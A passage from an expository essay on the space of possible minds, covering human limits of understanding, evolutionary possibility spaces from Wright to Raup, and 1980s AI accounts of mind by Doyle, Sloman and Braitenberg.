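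But when she reaches the end, she may have no idea why the answer is right. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. So the pencil removes a limit on what people can produce and check, but they may still be unable to understand the result. Deutsch would agree that following rules is not explaining. On his view, people explain things by guessing and then criticising their guesses. But then the universality of computers no longer supports his conclusion, and he needs a separate reason to think that guessing and criticising can reach every explanation. He points to how far science has gone beyond anything our ancestors needed, for example in explaining what happens inside stars. That is impressive, but a list of questions people have answered can't include any that they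 are unable to answer.

AI systems settled many old mathematical questions in 2026, and some of the proofs test whether people can follow reasoning they did not produce. One is the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found it by running a non-public Anthropic model, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but was confident in it because Lean, a program that checks proofs, had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), published an explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, prepared with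 some help from Anthropic's public models. It organises the proof into four main steps and connects each to earlier mathematics. The case is good evidence that people can understand a proof they had not managed to find. It does not settle whether any truths are closed to us, because two humans posed the question in concepts humans already had, and Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved it themselves with some more years. If the experts had failed to follow the proof, that would not have settled it either, because they might only have needed longer.

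The remaining disagreement is about whether extra time and memory would be enough for understanding. Suppose one of Nagel's nine-year-olds had a million years, a perfect memory and unlimited paper. If she would come to understand general relativity, her limit was practical all along, and ours may be too. If she would still be copying symbols that meant nothing to her, some differences between minds are differences of kind. Deutsch would expect her to understand, and McGinn would expect at least some problems to remain beyond her. We can't test this with real children, because their brains change as they grow up.

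Some truths may also have no explanation short enough for a human mind to take in. Computers in Moscow have found a seven-piece chess position in which one side can force checkmate, but only after 549 moves. The proof is an enormous search through possible positions, and nobody has found a simpler explanation. Anyone could check any part of it with a board and a pencil. A mind with a vastly larger working memory might see the whole proof at once, as a good player sees a checkmate in two.

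## Evidence from evolutionary models: counting what natural selection never built

Natural selection built every brain, including the human one, from the variants that mutation happened to supply. Genes come in separate units, so biologists can count how many variants there could have been. The number is so large that nearly all the possible variants must have gone untried. Finding out how many of the untried ones would have worked is much harder.

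### Wright's peaks and valleys

In 1932 Sewall Wright presented his theory of evolution to an international congress of geneticists. The organiser, his former mentor Edward East, feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics, so Wright used pictures. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, goes through Wright's paper step by step.

When Wright was writing, geneticists knew of about 400 mutations in fruit flies, and their guesses at the number of genes in higher organisms started at 1,000. Wright supposed that there were 1,000 genes with ten variants each. Choosing one variant of each gene gives 10^1,000 possible combinations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles. A species can therefore vary enough for almost every individual to be genetically unique and still occupy what Wright called "an infinitesimal portion" of the possible combinations.

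He then arranged the combinations by how many changes separate them. Five genes with two variants each give 2^5, or 32, combinations. Each is one change away from five others, because any of the five genes can change, and two changes away from ten others, one for each pair of genes. An accurate drawing needs five dimensions, plus a sixth for how well each combination does. For 1,000 genes with ten variants each, it would need about 9,000 dimensions, because every gene has nine alternatives to its present variant.

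Wright drew a flat map with contour lines anyway, and this became known as a fitness landscape. The peaks are gene combinations that work well together, and the valleys are combinations that work badly. Selection moves a species uphill to the nearest peak and keeps it there, since every small step from the top leads down, even though higher peaks may lie across a valley. Wright thought the central problem of evolution was how species get from lower peaks to higher ones.

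His solution was that species often split into many small groups. Chance strongly affects which genes spread in a small group, so one group may drift down through a valley and reach the foot of a higher peak. Selection then moves the group up that peak, and its migrants spread the better combination of genes to the rest of the species. Biologists still disagree about whether this happens often enough to matter. Pigliucci cites a 2007 study that seems to undermine one of the best-known examples, a desert plant with blue and white flowers.

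### The Library of Babel and the Library of Mendel

Wright's 10^1,000 was an underestimate, since he knew nothing of DNA. In *The Library of Babel* (1941), the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible 410-page book with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line. Each book has 1,312,000 characters. Borges allowed 25 symbols, so the library holds 25^1,312,000 books, nearly all of them nonsense. That number is about 1.8 million digits long.

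Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, used Borges's library to explain evolution. He changed the figures to 100 symbols and a million characters a book, which gives 100^1,000,000 books. He thought words like "astronomical" fell comically short of such numbers, so he used "Vast", with a capital, for "Very-much-more-than-astronomically", and "Vanishing" for the matching tiny fractions. The library contains *Moby Dick* and about 100 million copies of it with a single misprint, because there are a million places for a misprint and 99 wrong characters to put in each. The copies with 1,000 misprints, which would still be readable, are Vast in number but a Vanishing share of the library, so someone who wandered in at random would almost certainly never find one.

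Dennett's "Library of Mendel" holds every possible genome. DNA has four letters, and a human genome is about 3 billion letters long, which would fill 3,000 of his volumes. The number of different sequences of that length is 4^3,000,000,000, or about 10^1,800,000,000. Writing this number out would fill nearly 1,400 of Borges's books. Even if 10^50 organisms had lived on Earth, a very generous assumption, and no two had the same genome, the untried share of the library would be 99.999...%, with about 1.8 billion nines.

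Most of these sequences are gibberish. A cell has to read a genome, make proteins from it in the right order and amounts, and build a body in which they all work together. A random string of letters is no more likely to make this possible than random typing is to produce a usable recipe. Dennett considers the reply that a sequence that is gibberish to our cells might be a fine recipe to some other reader, just as anyone can invent a language, "Babelish", in which a given page of nonsense tells a wonderful story. But real languages have to be compact and regular, so there are Vanishingly few of them compared with the number of texts, and most texts will be nonsense in all of them.

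This seems right for DNA. But Dennett writes that the Vast majority of sequences are "surely" gibberish and doesn't estimate how many are exceptions, and there is still no good way to do so. The MIT Press Reader's *Biological Babel* says that biologists don't yet have a theory to predict where the meaningful sequences lie.

A creature that has never existed may be missing because selection eliminated it or because the mutations it needed never occurred, a distinction Dennett takes from the biologist Mark Ridley. The arithmetic shows that the second reason is enough to explain most absences. Your grandparents, for example, could have had an enormous number of other children, and nothing was wrong with the ones they didn't have.

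### Possibility by degrees

Dennett distinguishes four grades of possibility, each narrower than the one before. Something is *logically* possible if it can be described without contradiction. Superman, who flies faster than light, is logically possible, but "Duperman", who flies faster than light without moving anywhere, is not. Superman is not *physically* possible, because nothing travels faster than light. A small horse with big enough wings might be physically possible, but whether it is *biologically* possible depends on its bones, its food and how it would grow. Something is *historically* possible if the chance to produce it has not already passed. A mammal with six limbs might once have been possible on Earth, but mammals descend from four-finned fish that came ashore, and their development may now be too firmly built around four limbs to change.

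Dennett admits that people contest every one of these boundaries. It is hard to say, for example, whether six-limbed mammals are impossible or only extremely unlikely. So he proposes to replace the yes-or-no question of biological possibility with accessibility. On his definition, something is biologically possible if it is an actual instance of an accessible genome, or a feature of what such a genome produces. Whether a genome is accessible depends on where in the library one starts and how one can travel from there. Glow-in-the-dark plants were very far away when breeders could only cross one plant with another, but genetic engineers brought them close by inserting a firefly gene.

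Dennett defines biological possibility in terms of physical possibility, which he takes as already settled, so his use of "accessible", meaning "possible to reach", doesn't seem circular. A more serious problem for mapping minds is that he counts engineers and their tools as products of evolution. A chess program is then a product of human genomes that already exist, so it lies at no distance from us in the Library of Mendel. The library may be a good way to measure how far a horse is from a flying horse, but not how far either is from a machine.

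The difference between two genomes is also a poor guide to the difference between the bodies they produce. A small change in DNA can have a large effect, and some intermediate bodies may be impossible for any genome to produce. Dennett cites mathematical models by James Murray in which the process that colours an animal's coat can easily produce a spotted animal with a striped tail, but not a striped animal with a spotted tail.

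Pigliucci describes a case that biologists have tested. Mammals' molars develop one after another from front to back, and Kathryn Kavanagh and colleagues proposed that the size of each depends on a balance between molecules that promote growth and molecules that inhibit it. Their model predicts that if the second molar is 80% as large as the first, the third will be about 60% as large as the first. David Polly compared the model with 35 living and extinct species, and only three bears, three raccoons and the horse did not fit. Many possible kinds of teeth may therefore never have evolved because of how teeth grow, even if an animal could chew perfectly well with them.

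### From WORD to GENE

Some people saw the size of these spaces as an objection to Darwin. In 1969 Frank Salisbury argued that there are far more possible proteins than could ever have existed on Earth, so mutation would have almost no chance of finding one that works. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so a short protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130.

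Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural Selection and the Concept of a Protein Space*, replied with a word game that he had first used in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962). The player turns one word into another by changing a letter at a time, and every step has to be a real word. WORD becomes GENE like this:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

Each word stands for a protein, and each change of letter for a mutation that replaces one amino acid. The intermediate proteins have to work because selection will usually eliminate one that doesn't before a second mutation can repair it. So evolution only has to get from one working protein to a neighbouring one, not search the whole space. Maynard Smith worked out when this is possible.

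Let N be the number of proteins that are one mutation away from a working protein, and let f be the fraction of those that do at least as well in some environment. The working proteins form a connected network if

fN > 1

If each protein has on average half a working neighbour, most paths end after a step or two, but if each has two, the number of proteins within reach roughly doubles with every step. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, since each amino acid could change into 19 others. A single mutation can produce only about 1,000 of these because of the way DNA codes for amino acids. So f, the fraction of neighbours that work, has to be greater than about 1 in 1,000 for paths to continue.

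This can hold even if fewer than one in 1,000 of all sequences work, as the word game shows. A four-letter word has 100 neighbours, meaning strings that differ from it in one letter. North American Scrabble allows about 4,000 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, which is fewer than one in 100. If these words were scattered at random, players of the word game would often get stuck. But at least ten of WORD's 100 neighbours are words: CORD, FORD, LORD, WARD, WOOD, WORE, WORK, WORM, WORN and WORT. Words cluster because they share the same patterns of vowels and consonants. Only about one in 7 million eight-letter strings is a word, and Maynard Smith describes these words as small islands in a sea of nonsense.

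He thought working proteins are more like four-letter words. His original reason was that he was "a convinced Darwinist" and evolution had happened, so fN had to be greater than 1. That inference is fair if you already accept evolution, but it wouldn't persuade a doubter. By 1970 he could add that many amino-acid changes make little difference to how a protein works. He ended with questions that a protein space lets us ask, including what fraction of the working network evolution has explored and what fraction of useful proteins it can never reach.

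### Ridges that a flat map hides

Maynard Smith's condition is also a problem for Wright's picture. In *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, the biologist Gavrilets credits Wright's 1932 paper with drawing attention to the effects of chance and of how species divide into groups. But in the 1990s Gavrilets showed that a landscape with thousands of dimensions behaves very differently from one with two.

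Suppose that a creature with genes A and B would do better with a and b. Creatures with Ab or aB die, so on a map of these two genes a valley blocks the way. Now add a third gene, with variants C and c, and suppose that c makes the dangerous combinations harmless. The creature can then get across by the following route, on which every intermediate survives:

ABC → ABc → Abc → abc → abC

The detour takes four steps instead of two. A flat map of the first two genes would not show it, and each extra gene adds more possible detours.

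Gavrilets borrowed his mathematics from percolation theory, which physicists use to work out when a liquid can flow through a porous material. Suppose that each square of a huge chessboard is viable or fatal at random, and that a species can move only between viable squares that share an edge. A connected path across the board exists only if at least about 59% of the squares are viable. In Wright's space of 1,000 genes, each combination has 9,000 neighbours instead of four, and a network spanning the space appears once about one combination in 9,000 is viable. This matches Maynard Smith's condition, fN > 1. Gavrilets called such landscapes "holey" because they look more like a plain full of holes that a species can walk around than like mountains.

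If this is right, Wright's central problem may not arise, since a species would seldom have to cross a valley. Pigliucci also doubts there was a problem in the first place. Selection removes creatures that aren't good enough, and a species that is good enough to survive may be under no pressure to move to a higher peak. Wright admitted in 1988, the year he died, that he had become dissatisfied with two-dimensional diagrams, but he saw no need to change them.

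The calculation assumes that viable combinations are scattered at random, but real ones probably cluster, as words do. Clustering makes it easier to move between nearby combinations but less certain that the network extends everywhere. Even if the network is connected, a species wandering along ridges of roughly equal fitness could take longer than the age of the Earth to reach a particular design.

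Pigliucci comes close to recommending that biologists drop the landscape metaphor. At a minimum, he wants them to say whether the points on it are individual genotypes, the gene frequencies of whole populations, or bodies, and not to trust intuitions based on hills and valleys. The same caution applies to drawings of possible minds, where a gap between two kinds of mind may appear only because the drawing has two axes.

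### Raup's shells

Spaces of sequences are easy to count but say little about what the creatures look like. In 1966 the American palaeontologist David Raup defined a space of shapes instead. He treated a coiled shell as a tube that widens as it winds around an axis, and described it with four parameters:

- **W** is how many times larger the spiral becomes with each full turn.
- **D** is how far the tube lies from the axis, as the distance to its inner edge divided by the distance to its outer edge.
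- **T** is how far the tube moves along the axis as it winds. It is zero for a flat spiral and high for a tall, pointed snail shell.
- **S** is the shape of the tube in cross-section.

If a flat shell with W = 2 and D = 0.3 has its outer edge 10 centimetres from the axis, the inner edge of the tube is 3 centimetres from the axis. One turn earlier, the outer edge was at 5 centimetres, so the new turn overlaps the old one. In a shell of the same size with W = 4 and D = 0.5, the inner edge is at 5 centimetres and the previous turn reached only 2.5, so there is a gap between the turns and the shell is an open coil. The turns touch whenever W × D is 1 or less. Most ammonoids, extinct relatives of the squid, have touching turns.

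Ubukata calls a space of this type a "theoretical morphospace", the set of forms that a mathematical model can generate. Most other maps of form start from measurements of real animals, so they can show a gap between known animals but not what forms would fill it. Raup could use a computer to draw a shell from any part of his space, including parts where nobody had found one.

Real shells occupy a small part of the space. Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva (2002), in *Shell Geometry in Paleozoic Ammonoids*, report that Raup's sample of ammonoids included 405 genera. Raup concluded that their shapes were not the best possible for any single function, and that they lay in a region that keeps several problems small at once. So engineering explains why part of the space is empty, and anyone can check this by considering how an imaginary shell would float or break. Saunders and colleagues, who later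 studied older ammonoids, list luck in their title alongside function, ancestry and outside events.

The percentage of the space that shells occupy depends on how the axes are drawn. Shells with W between 1 and 5 take up 44% of the W axis if it stops at 10. But clam shells flare so quickly that a map that includes them needs values of W in the thousands and beyond. If the axis runs to a million, shells with W between 1 and 5 take up 0.0004% of it, or 12% on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies W by ten. Equal steps in W and D also don't make equal differences to a shell's shape. The claim that most of the space is empty holds however the axes are drawn, because large regions contain no shells.

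### What carries over to minds

Raup could write a formula for shells because a shell grows by repeating one simple process. Genomes are written in four letters, and proteins are built from 20 amino acids. Minds have no agreed alphabet or formula. The closest thing to an alphabet is Yampolskiy's proposal to treat every mind as a program, and so as a string of binary digits. These strings form a library much like Borges's and raise the same problem about readers, because a string is a program only for a machine that can run it.

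The number of sequences in a library includes different spellings of the same thing. Several three-letter groups of DNA can code for the same amino acid, so on average about 10^48 different DNA sequences produce any given protein of 100 amino acids. Nobody knows how many genomes or programs would produce what we would call the same mind.

The human share of the Library of Mendel is easy to reason about. Even if people could differ at only a million places in their DNA, with two possible letters at each, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible human genomes, a number with about 300,000 digits. The number of sequences in the Library has 1.8 billion digits, so the human share is Vanishing, which gives a precise sense to the claim that humans fill a tiny part of the space. But octopuses fill a tiny part too, and most of the sequences in the Library are gibberish. To learn whether human minds are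 a small part of the possible *minds*, we would need to know how many of the other sequences would produce a creature with a mind, and how different those minds would be from ours.

The idea of accessibility carries over better, because it applies to any process that changes a design in steps and needs a working design after each step. A species has to survive every generation as its brain evolves. An engineer can take a machine apart, leave it broken for a month and put it back together differently, so some designs that evolution could not reach may be easy to build. Some designs that evolution did reach may be hard to build, since nobody has ever built anything that grows from a single cell.

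### Maps of cognition

Some researchers have tried to apply Raup's approach to cognition without a formula. In January 2026, Solé and colleagues published three maps on which they placed real systems by judgement, along axes they chose. They argue that the empty regions are not accidental, and attribute them to evolutionary history, physical limits and the limits of what engineers can design. They add that the large gaps in the map of organisms and cell assemblies without brains "do not indicate impossible forms of cognition". Evolution tends to stay with a narrow set of workable designs, and laboratories mostly build what they already know how to study.

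The map doesn't show which of these explanations is right for a particular gap. Raup could draw a shell from an empty region and examine it, but Solé and colleagues can't generate an imaginary mind from its coordinates. Their best test is to try to build something that would fall in the gap.

Researchers have begun to fill some of the gaps. Organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate an organ, usually stay shapeless in a uniform environment, but brain organoids grown on chips with a controlled flow of fluid develop layers like those of the cortex. José Halloy and colleagues put small robots with the right chemical cues and movements among insects, which accepted them as members of the group. The robots could then change the group's decisions even when outnumbered. Solé and colleagues think such hybrids of living and artificial parts are perhaps the best way to reach the empty regions.

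On the third map, of pairs made up of a person and an AI system, one region was empty for most of the history of computing because no system combined high cognitive complexity with rich conversation. Large language models now fill that region, so its emptiness in 2015 did not mean such systems were impossible.

This third map also shows how unsettled the axes are. In the text, they are the AI's complexity, how much control the human keeps, and how deep the exchange between them is. In the drawing's caption, human complexity replaces human control. A brilliant person who trusts a chatbot completely would be in quite different places on the two versions.

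Solé and colleagues do give one axis a mathematical definition. They start with a function V that measures how far a system is from falling apart, through running out of energy for example. J is the expected total of V over some period. The system's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and its agency is how strongly J depends on that rule:

agency = |∂J/∂π|

If a lizard's survival depends on when it moves into the shade, its agency is high.

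Oddly, the formula gives a goldfish in a well-kept tank less agency than the same goldfish in a pond, because the tank's owner will feed it whatever it does. The formula therefore measures an animal and its situation together, and a map that used it would have to put the same mind in several places. Solé and colleagues don't compute it for the systems on their map, whose positions remain estimates. It could still be useful, because two researchers who disagreed about where to put a robot would at least know what to measure.

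A region on a map of possible minds can also be empty because of the concepts that define the map's axes. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) maps minds by how human-like they are and by their capacity for consciousness. One region of this map, the "void of inscrutability", is empty because, it argues, our concept of consciousness could not apply to something whose behaviour was truly inscrutable, however complex that behaviour was. This is close to Davidson's argument about languages that nobody could translate. Neither evolution nor engineering could fill the void, because anything people understood well enough to call conscious would no longer be inscrutable.

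## Arguments from design: maps of possible minds in 1980s artificial intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence can work out what a system could do from a description of how its parts fit together, whether or not anyone has built it. Nobody has a formula for minds like Raup's for shells, but two of these researchers proposed a science of minds based on such descriptions, Jon Doyle of Carnegie-Mellon University in 1982 and Aaron Sloman in 1984.

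### Doyle's definition of a mind

Cognitive science was then a young field, and textbooks introduced it as a mixture of psychology, AI and whatever else might help. In *The Foundations of Psychology*, Doyle (1982) complained that this was a recipe for a stew and proposed instead that "cognitive science is the study of all possible minds". Psychologists would study the minds people have, and AI researchers would look for interesting minds a computer could run.

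Doyle didn't want the laws of physics to limit the subject either. Physicists can prove that some weights are too heavy for any human to lift, but the idea of someone who could lift any weight still makes sense. He thought the known limits on what machines can compute were probably also facts about our universe, so machines in another universe might compute more. Doyle's space can therefore include Aquinas's angel, which Yampolskiy's space of programs excludes.

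To define a mind, Doyle starts from functionalism, the view that a belief or a desire is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of its material. His example is a machine that sells sodas for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). Four rules describe it completely:

| Credit so far | Coin inserted | What the machine does | Credit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
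| None | Nickel | Nothing | 5 cents |
| None | Dime | Dispenses a soda | None |
| 5 cents | Nickel | Dispenses a soda | None |
| 5 cents | Dime | Dispenses a soda and a nickel | None |

The rules don't mention gears or microchips, so machines built very differently could all follow them. "5 cents of credit" is just the state in which inserting a nickel or a dime produces a soda.

Doyle preferred functionalism to two older views. Philosophical behaviourists tried to translate statements about beliefs into statements about behaviour. They might translate "Fred believes his program has a bug" as "Fred is disposed to log in and fix it". But Fred may also believe the computer is down, or want to work slowly because he is paid by the hour, so nobody can predict what he will do without mentioning his other beliefs and desires. Identity theorists equated mental states with brain states. Doyle, following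 Jerry Fodor, replied that there are probably very many ways to build a mind out of matter, just as very many objects can serve as money.

The soda machine's rules still need one correction before they describe a mind in Doyle's sense. They refer to sodas, but the machine only sends a signal that opens the jaws of the dispenser. If the rack is empty, no can comes out, and the machine carries on as if one had. Doyle calls a theory of a system "narrowly realized" if it refers only to the system's own inner parts. To meet that standard, "dispenses a soda" has to become "sends the release signal", and "receives a dime" should become something like "the coin sensor registers ten cents", because a metal slug of the right size and weight would have the same effect.

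A narrow theory of Fred can therefore mention his belief that there is a bug, but not whether there is one. Doyle thought that philosophers and AI researchers reached this restriction separately. Philosophers wanted to predict behaviour, and Fred will hunt for the bug whether or not it exists. AI researchers wanted machines that could revise their own beliefs, and such a machine can use only its own present state.

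Doyle had worked on programs of this kind, which store the reasons for each belief. Suppose a program believes a meeting is at three because the calendar lists it and no cancellation has arrived. When a cancellation arrives, the program drops this belief without checking whether the meeting is really off. It also drops other beliefs that depended on it, such as the belief that someone needs a taxi at half past two.

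He then used this convergence to define the possible minds as all the narrowly realized theories. This seems to go too far, because the convergence is a good reason to describe minds narrowly, but not to think that everything with a narrow description is a mind.

### Doyle's four dimensions and the universe as a mind

An advantage of such a broad definition, in Doyle's view, was that it left several disputed questions open. Researchers could use them to classify minds instead of settling them in advance. He named four:

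- **Ontology** is the kinds of mental parts a mind has. They might be beliefs and desires, Freud's ego and id, or only links between stimuli and responses.
- **Complexity** is how many ways those parts can combine. Doyle's examples run from the soda machine to Tolstoy.
- **Effectiveness** is whether a mechanical procedure could do everything the mind does.
- **Determinateness** is whether each state of the mind can lead to only one next state or to several.

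These dimensions classify minds but, unlike a map, don't give distances between them. Minds might be ranked by complexity, but there is no defined distance between a Freudian mind and one made of beliefs and desires. Doyle wanted a classification in which any two minds with the same description would have the same structure.

Doyle also saw that the definition covers nearly everything. A theory of the whole universe can't refer to anything outside the universe, so it is narrow. If the known laws of physics are correct, the universe is a possible mind and those laws are its psychology. His other examples are the US economy together with a correct economic theory, *Hamlet* together with a correct analysis of the play, and the natural numbers together with the axioms of arithmetic.

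Doyle wrote that he had mixed feelings about this and found the apparent imperialism distasteful. He defended the generality on three grounds. It does no harm, because any scientist will first divide the space up again and hand physics back to the physicists. It is also unavoidable if the subject is to include both trivial minds and minds that no machine could have, and researchers can only call a mind bizarre or pointless by comparison with others. Finally, he saw a "hidden, underlying rightness" in the result, because theories, constitutions and articles of faith are all ideas in people's minds.

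The last defence fails, since being an idea in a mind is different from being a mind. The other two are reasonable if Doyle only wanted somewhere to start. But they mean that the definition doesn't separate minds from other things, so whoever divides the space up again will have to.

The definition also makes it harder to count minds. Doyle says that minds are relative to theories and are not natural objects. An engineer could describe the soda machine by its credit or by the voltages in its circuits, and each accurate description would give a different mind. Counting Doyle's minds would mean counting pairs of a thing and a way of describing it.

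### Sloman's refusal to draw a line

Sloman's 1984 chapter, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length, took another approach to the boundary. The chapter starts with familiar differences between adults and infants, among chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and between all of them and machines. Sloman adds that identical computers from one production line can behave very differently if they run different programs.

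He then rejects both the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without, and the idea of a smooth scale from less mind to more. He expects the space to have many divisions and "not two but many extremes". Its simplest members would be devices such as thermostats, which people don't usually think of as minds.

Doyle's space includes the soda machine because it meets his definition. Sloman can include a thermostat without deciding whether it has a mind, because he only wants to know what it can do and how. He proposed first surveying abilities, including internal ones such as recognising a face or enjoying a poem, and then looking for the mechanisms that explain why different systems have different abilities.

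Some of his later examples clarify what he meant by a division. A system can gradually get faster, but it can't gradually acquire the ability to nest one thought inside another. Suppose a creature can represent "Anna is angry". To represent "Ben is angry", it needs only another thought of the same kind. To represent "Anna thinks that Ben is angry", it needs to be able to nest thoughts. Once it can do that, it can in principle represent what Carla thinks Anna thinks, and so on without end.

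People lose track after a few layers, though, because their memory is limited. Someone who only tests behaviour may therefore see a sharp division between mechanisms as a gradual difference, so the survey of abilities could easily miss divisions that a study of mechanisms would find.

### Braitenberg's frightened and aggressive vehicles

In *Vehicles*, a short book also published in 1984, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg shows how hard it is to infer mechanisms from abilities. He describes a series of imaginary toy vehicles and invites readers to watch them as if they were animals. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each rear wheel. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, which turns faster when the sensor receives more light.

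Suppose there is a lamp ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 8 and the right sensor reads 5. Everything now depends on which wire goes where:

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor drives the wheel on its own side | 8 | 5 | The vehicle swerves right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades |
| Each sensor drives the opposite wheel | 5 | 8 | The vehicle swerves left, towards the lamp, and speeds up until it hits it |

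To an onlooker, the vehicle with uncrossed wires seems afraid of the lamp, and the one with crossed wires seems to attack it. Braitenberg calls them a coward and an aggressor. He then changes the connections so that light slows the motors down. The vehicle with uncrossed wires now turns towards the lamp, gently stops and stays facing it, which he describes as love.

Braitenberg called his general lesson the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Inventing a mechanism and seeing what it does is easy, but working out a mechanism from behaviour alone is hard, and people who try tend to imagine something more complicated than the truth. Someone who only watched the vehicles might well credit them with goals, and perhaps with a memory of earlier lamps.

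A frightened animal may still be more than a pair of wires, and a clever experiment can often tell a simple mechanism from a complicated one. If a lamp is straight ahead of Braitenberg's "coward", both sensors give the same reading, both wheels turn at the same speed, and the vehicle drives into the lamp it seemed to fear. Lissmann and Machin used the same strategy when they found two pots that an electric sense could not tell apart. The vehicles show why it is worth looking for such cases before putting an animal on a map according to how it seems to behave.

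Later vehicles have memories, form associations and make predictions. At one stage Braitenberg imagines the builder hurriedly copying vehicles that haven't yet fallen off a table, and making mistakes. A few of the mistakes are improvements, and soon some vehicles work very well for reasons the builder doesn't understand.

### Designs and the niches they fit

Sloman worried about the same possibility in the 1990s. Researchers had used simulated evolution to produce neural networks that controlled a robot successfully but that nobody seemed able to understand. If all minds were like that, a survey of mechanisms would be hopeless. *Can we design a mind* (Sloman 2002) defends the idea that the space of designs for minds has a structure people can understand, and rejects the view that evolved minds are a tangled mess that happens to work. Sloman had little evidence for this, and in 1996 he called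 his attitude "cautious optimism".

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, distinguishes design space, which contains possible designs for anything that behaves, from niche space, which contains possible sets of requirements, such as finding food, avoiding predators and raising young in a forest. Sloman proposed studying which designs suit which niches. He expected several designs to suit one niche in different ways, whereas the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued in the same period that intelligent aliens would think much as people do.

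Separating the space of designs from the space of niches removes the temptation to rank minds on one scale, because a design is good or bad only for a particular niche. Sloman applied this to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He thought the test covered a tiny part of niche space, since a machine that passed it easily might still be unable to learn to fly an airliner.

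Sloman also asked which processes can follow which routes through design space. A tadpole turns into a frog within one lifetime. He suspected that no environment could make a frog's egg develop into a giraffe, and he didn't know whether evolution could get from frogs to giraffes, perhaps by way of a simpler form. Dennett asked a similar question about which genomes are accessible in the Library of Mendel, but Sloman's routes include learning, cultural change and engineering as well as evolution. Sloman thought it might be physically impossible to assemble an adult human brain from its parts, but possible to grow one in a laboratory.

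### Three layers, in a deer and in a chess program

The most detailed part of Sloman's map concerns architecture, meaning a mind's parts and how they work together. He suggested that the human mind has three layers, which may have evolved at different times:

- The **reactive** layer responds automatically. When a condition occurs, the response follows unless another reaction blocks it. Each reaction has its own circuit, so many can happen at once.
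- The **deliberative** layer builds descriptions of possible actions in a temporary memory, compares them, and chooses one before doing anything.
- The **meta-management** layer watches the deliberative layer and evaluates how it is doing. It might detect that a problem has taken too long and is probably insoluble.

Sloman guessed that insects have only the reactive layer, and perhaps also deer, which can run with the herd soon after birth. If so, the sight of a wolf triggers a deer's flight while other circuits keep the deer balanced and close to the herd. If it then comes to a fence, the fence triggers its next response. A deer with a deliberative layer could compare going left with going right before it moved.

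The guess about deer is weakly supported. A fawn can run on its first day, which suggests that running needs little learning, but this isn't evidence of whether an adult deer can plan. A small brain doesn't prove that an animal only reacts, either. In the 1990s the biologists Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* on a platform from which they could see prey and two roundabout paths, only one of which led to it. The spiders had to climb down and lose sight of the prey before starting along either path, but they still took the correct one more often than expected by chance.

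A chess program has almost the opposite design, since nearly all of it is deliberative. Sloman notes that N options at each of K steps give about N^K combinations. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means about 30^4, or 810,000, sequences. Looking six ahead means 729 million. Trying these out on a real board would lose the game many times over, so the program tries them on a stored copy.

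The chess program has a thin reactive layer if it plays its opening moves from a stored list. Many programs also have a little meta-management, because they check the clock and search for longer when their best line suddenly looks bad. But they can't detect that their whole way of evaluating positions is faulty, or decide that they have played enough chess. The deer is far better at moving through a forest and the program at comparing hypothetical futures, so neither is a higher version of the other in the way that Aquinas thought one angel was of another.

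Thinking about design also shows where good features conflict. The deliberative layer uses the same temporary memory for every problem, so it can do little at once and needs some protection from interruption. Sloman proposed a filter that lets only sufficiently urgent matters through. People can work around this limit by practising, which seems to move a skill into the reactive layer. With experience, for example, a driver no longer has to think about every gear change and can hold a conversation at the same time. Sloman also suspected that fast, dedicated circuits would be hard to monitor in detail, so meta-management might receive only simplified and sometimes misleading reports, "not unlike senior management in a large organisation".

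Some AI researchers hoped to build agents with all of humanity's strengths and none of its weaknesses. Sloman replied that this may be impossible, because some weaknesses may be unavoidable results of the mechanisms that produce the strengths. He thought some human emotions arise in this way, when the reactive layer keeps producing new motives while the deliberative layer is overloaded. If so, a purely reactive animal couldn't have those emotions, and neither could a machine without competing motives.

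### Which words apply to which minds

*Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman 2002) extends this point from emotions to words about the mind in general. Physicists' theory of atoms gave chemists better concepts of elements and compounds, and a theory of a mind's architecture should likewise give us better concepts of its states. But there is only one physical universe, while there are many kinds of mind, so each architecture will need its own family of concepts. A flea and a chimpanzee may both be "aware", but Sloman thinks the word means very different things in the two cases. Similarly, a brain scientist who studies emotion in rats and a psychologist who studies it in adult humans may be investigating different things without realising it, because rats may have no meta-management layer.

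He concludes that a question such as "Which animals are conscious?" may have no definite answer, because "consciousness" refers to a loose cluster of abilities with no agreed core. He thinks researchers should choose a more exact concept, such as the ability to monitor one's own reasoning, and ask which animals have that.

Nagel would say that this leaves out what an experience is like for the creature that has it. Sloman replied in 1996 that most writing about consciousness and introspection is of doubtful value because the writers have no theory of an architecture that anyone could implement. That is a fair complaint about vague theories, but it doesn't answer Nagel, whose question would remain however precise the theory was. Sloman's map is therefore much more useful for understanding what minds can do than for finding out which of them feel anything.

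### Dennett's four kinds of creature

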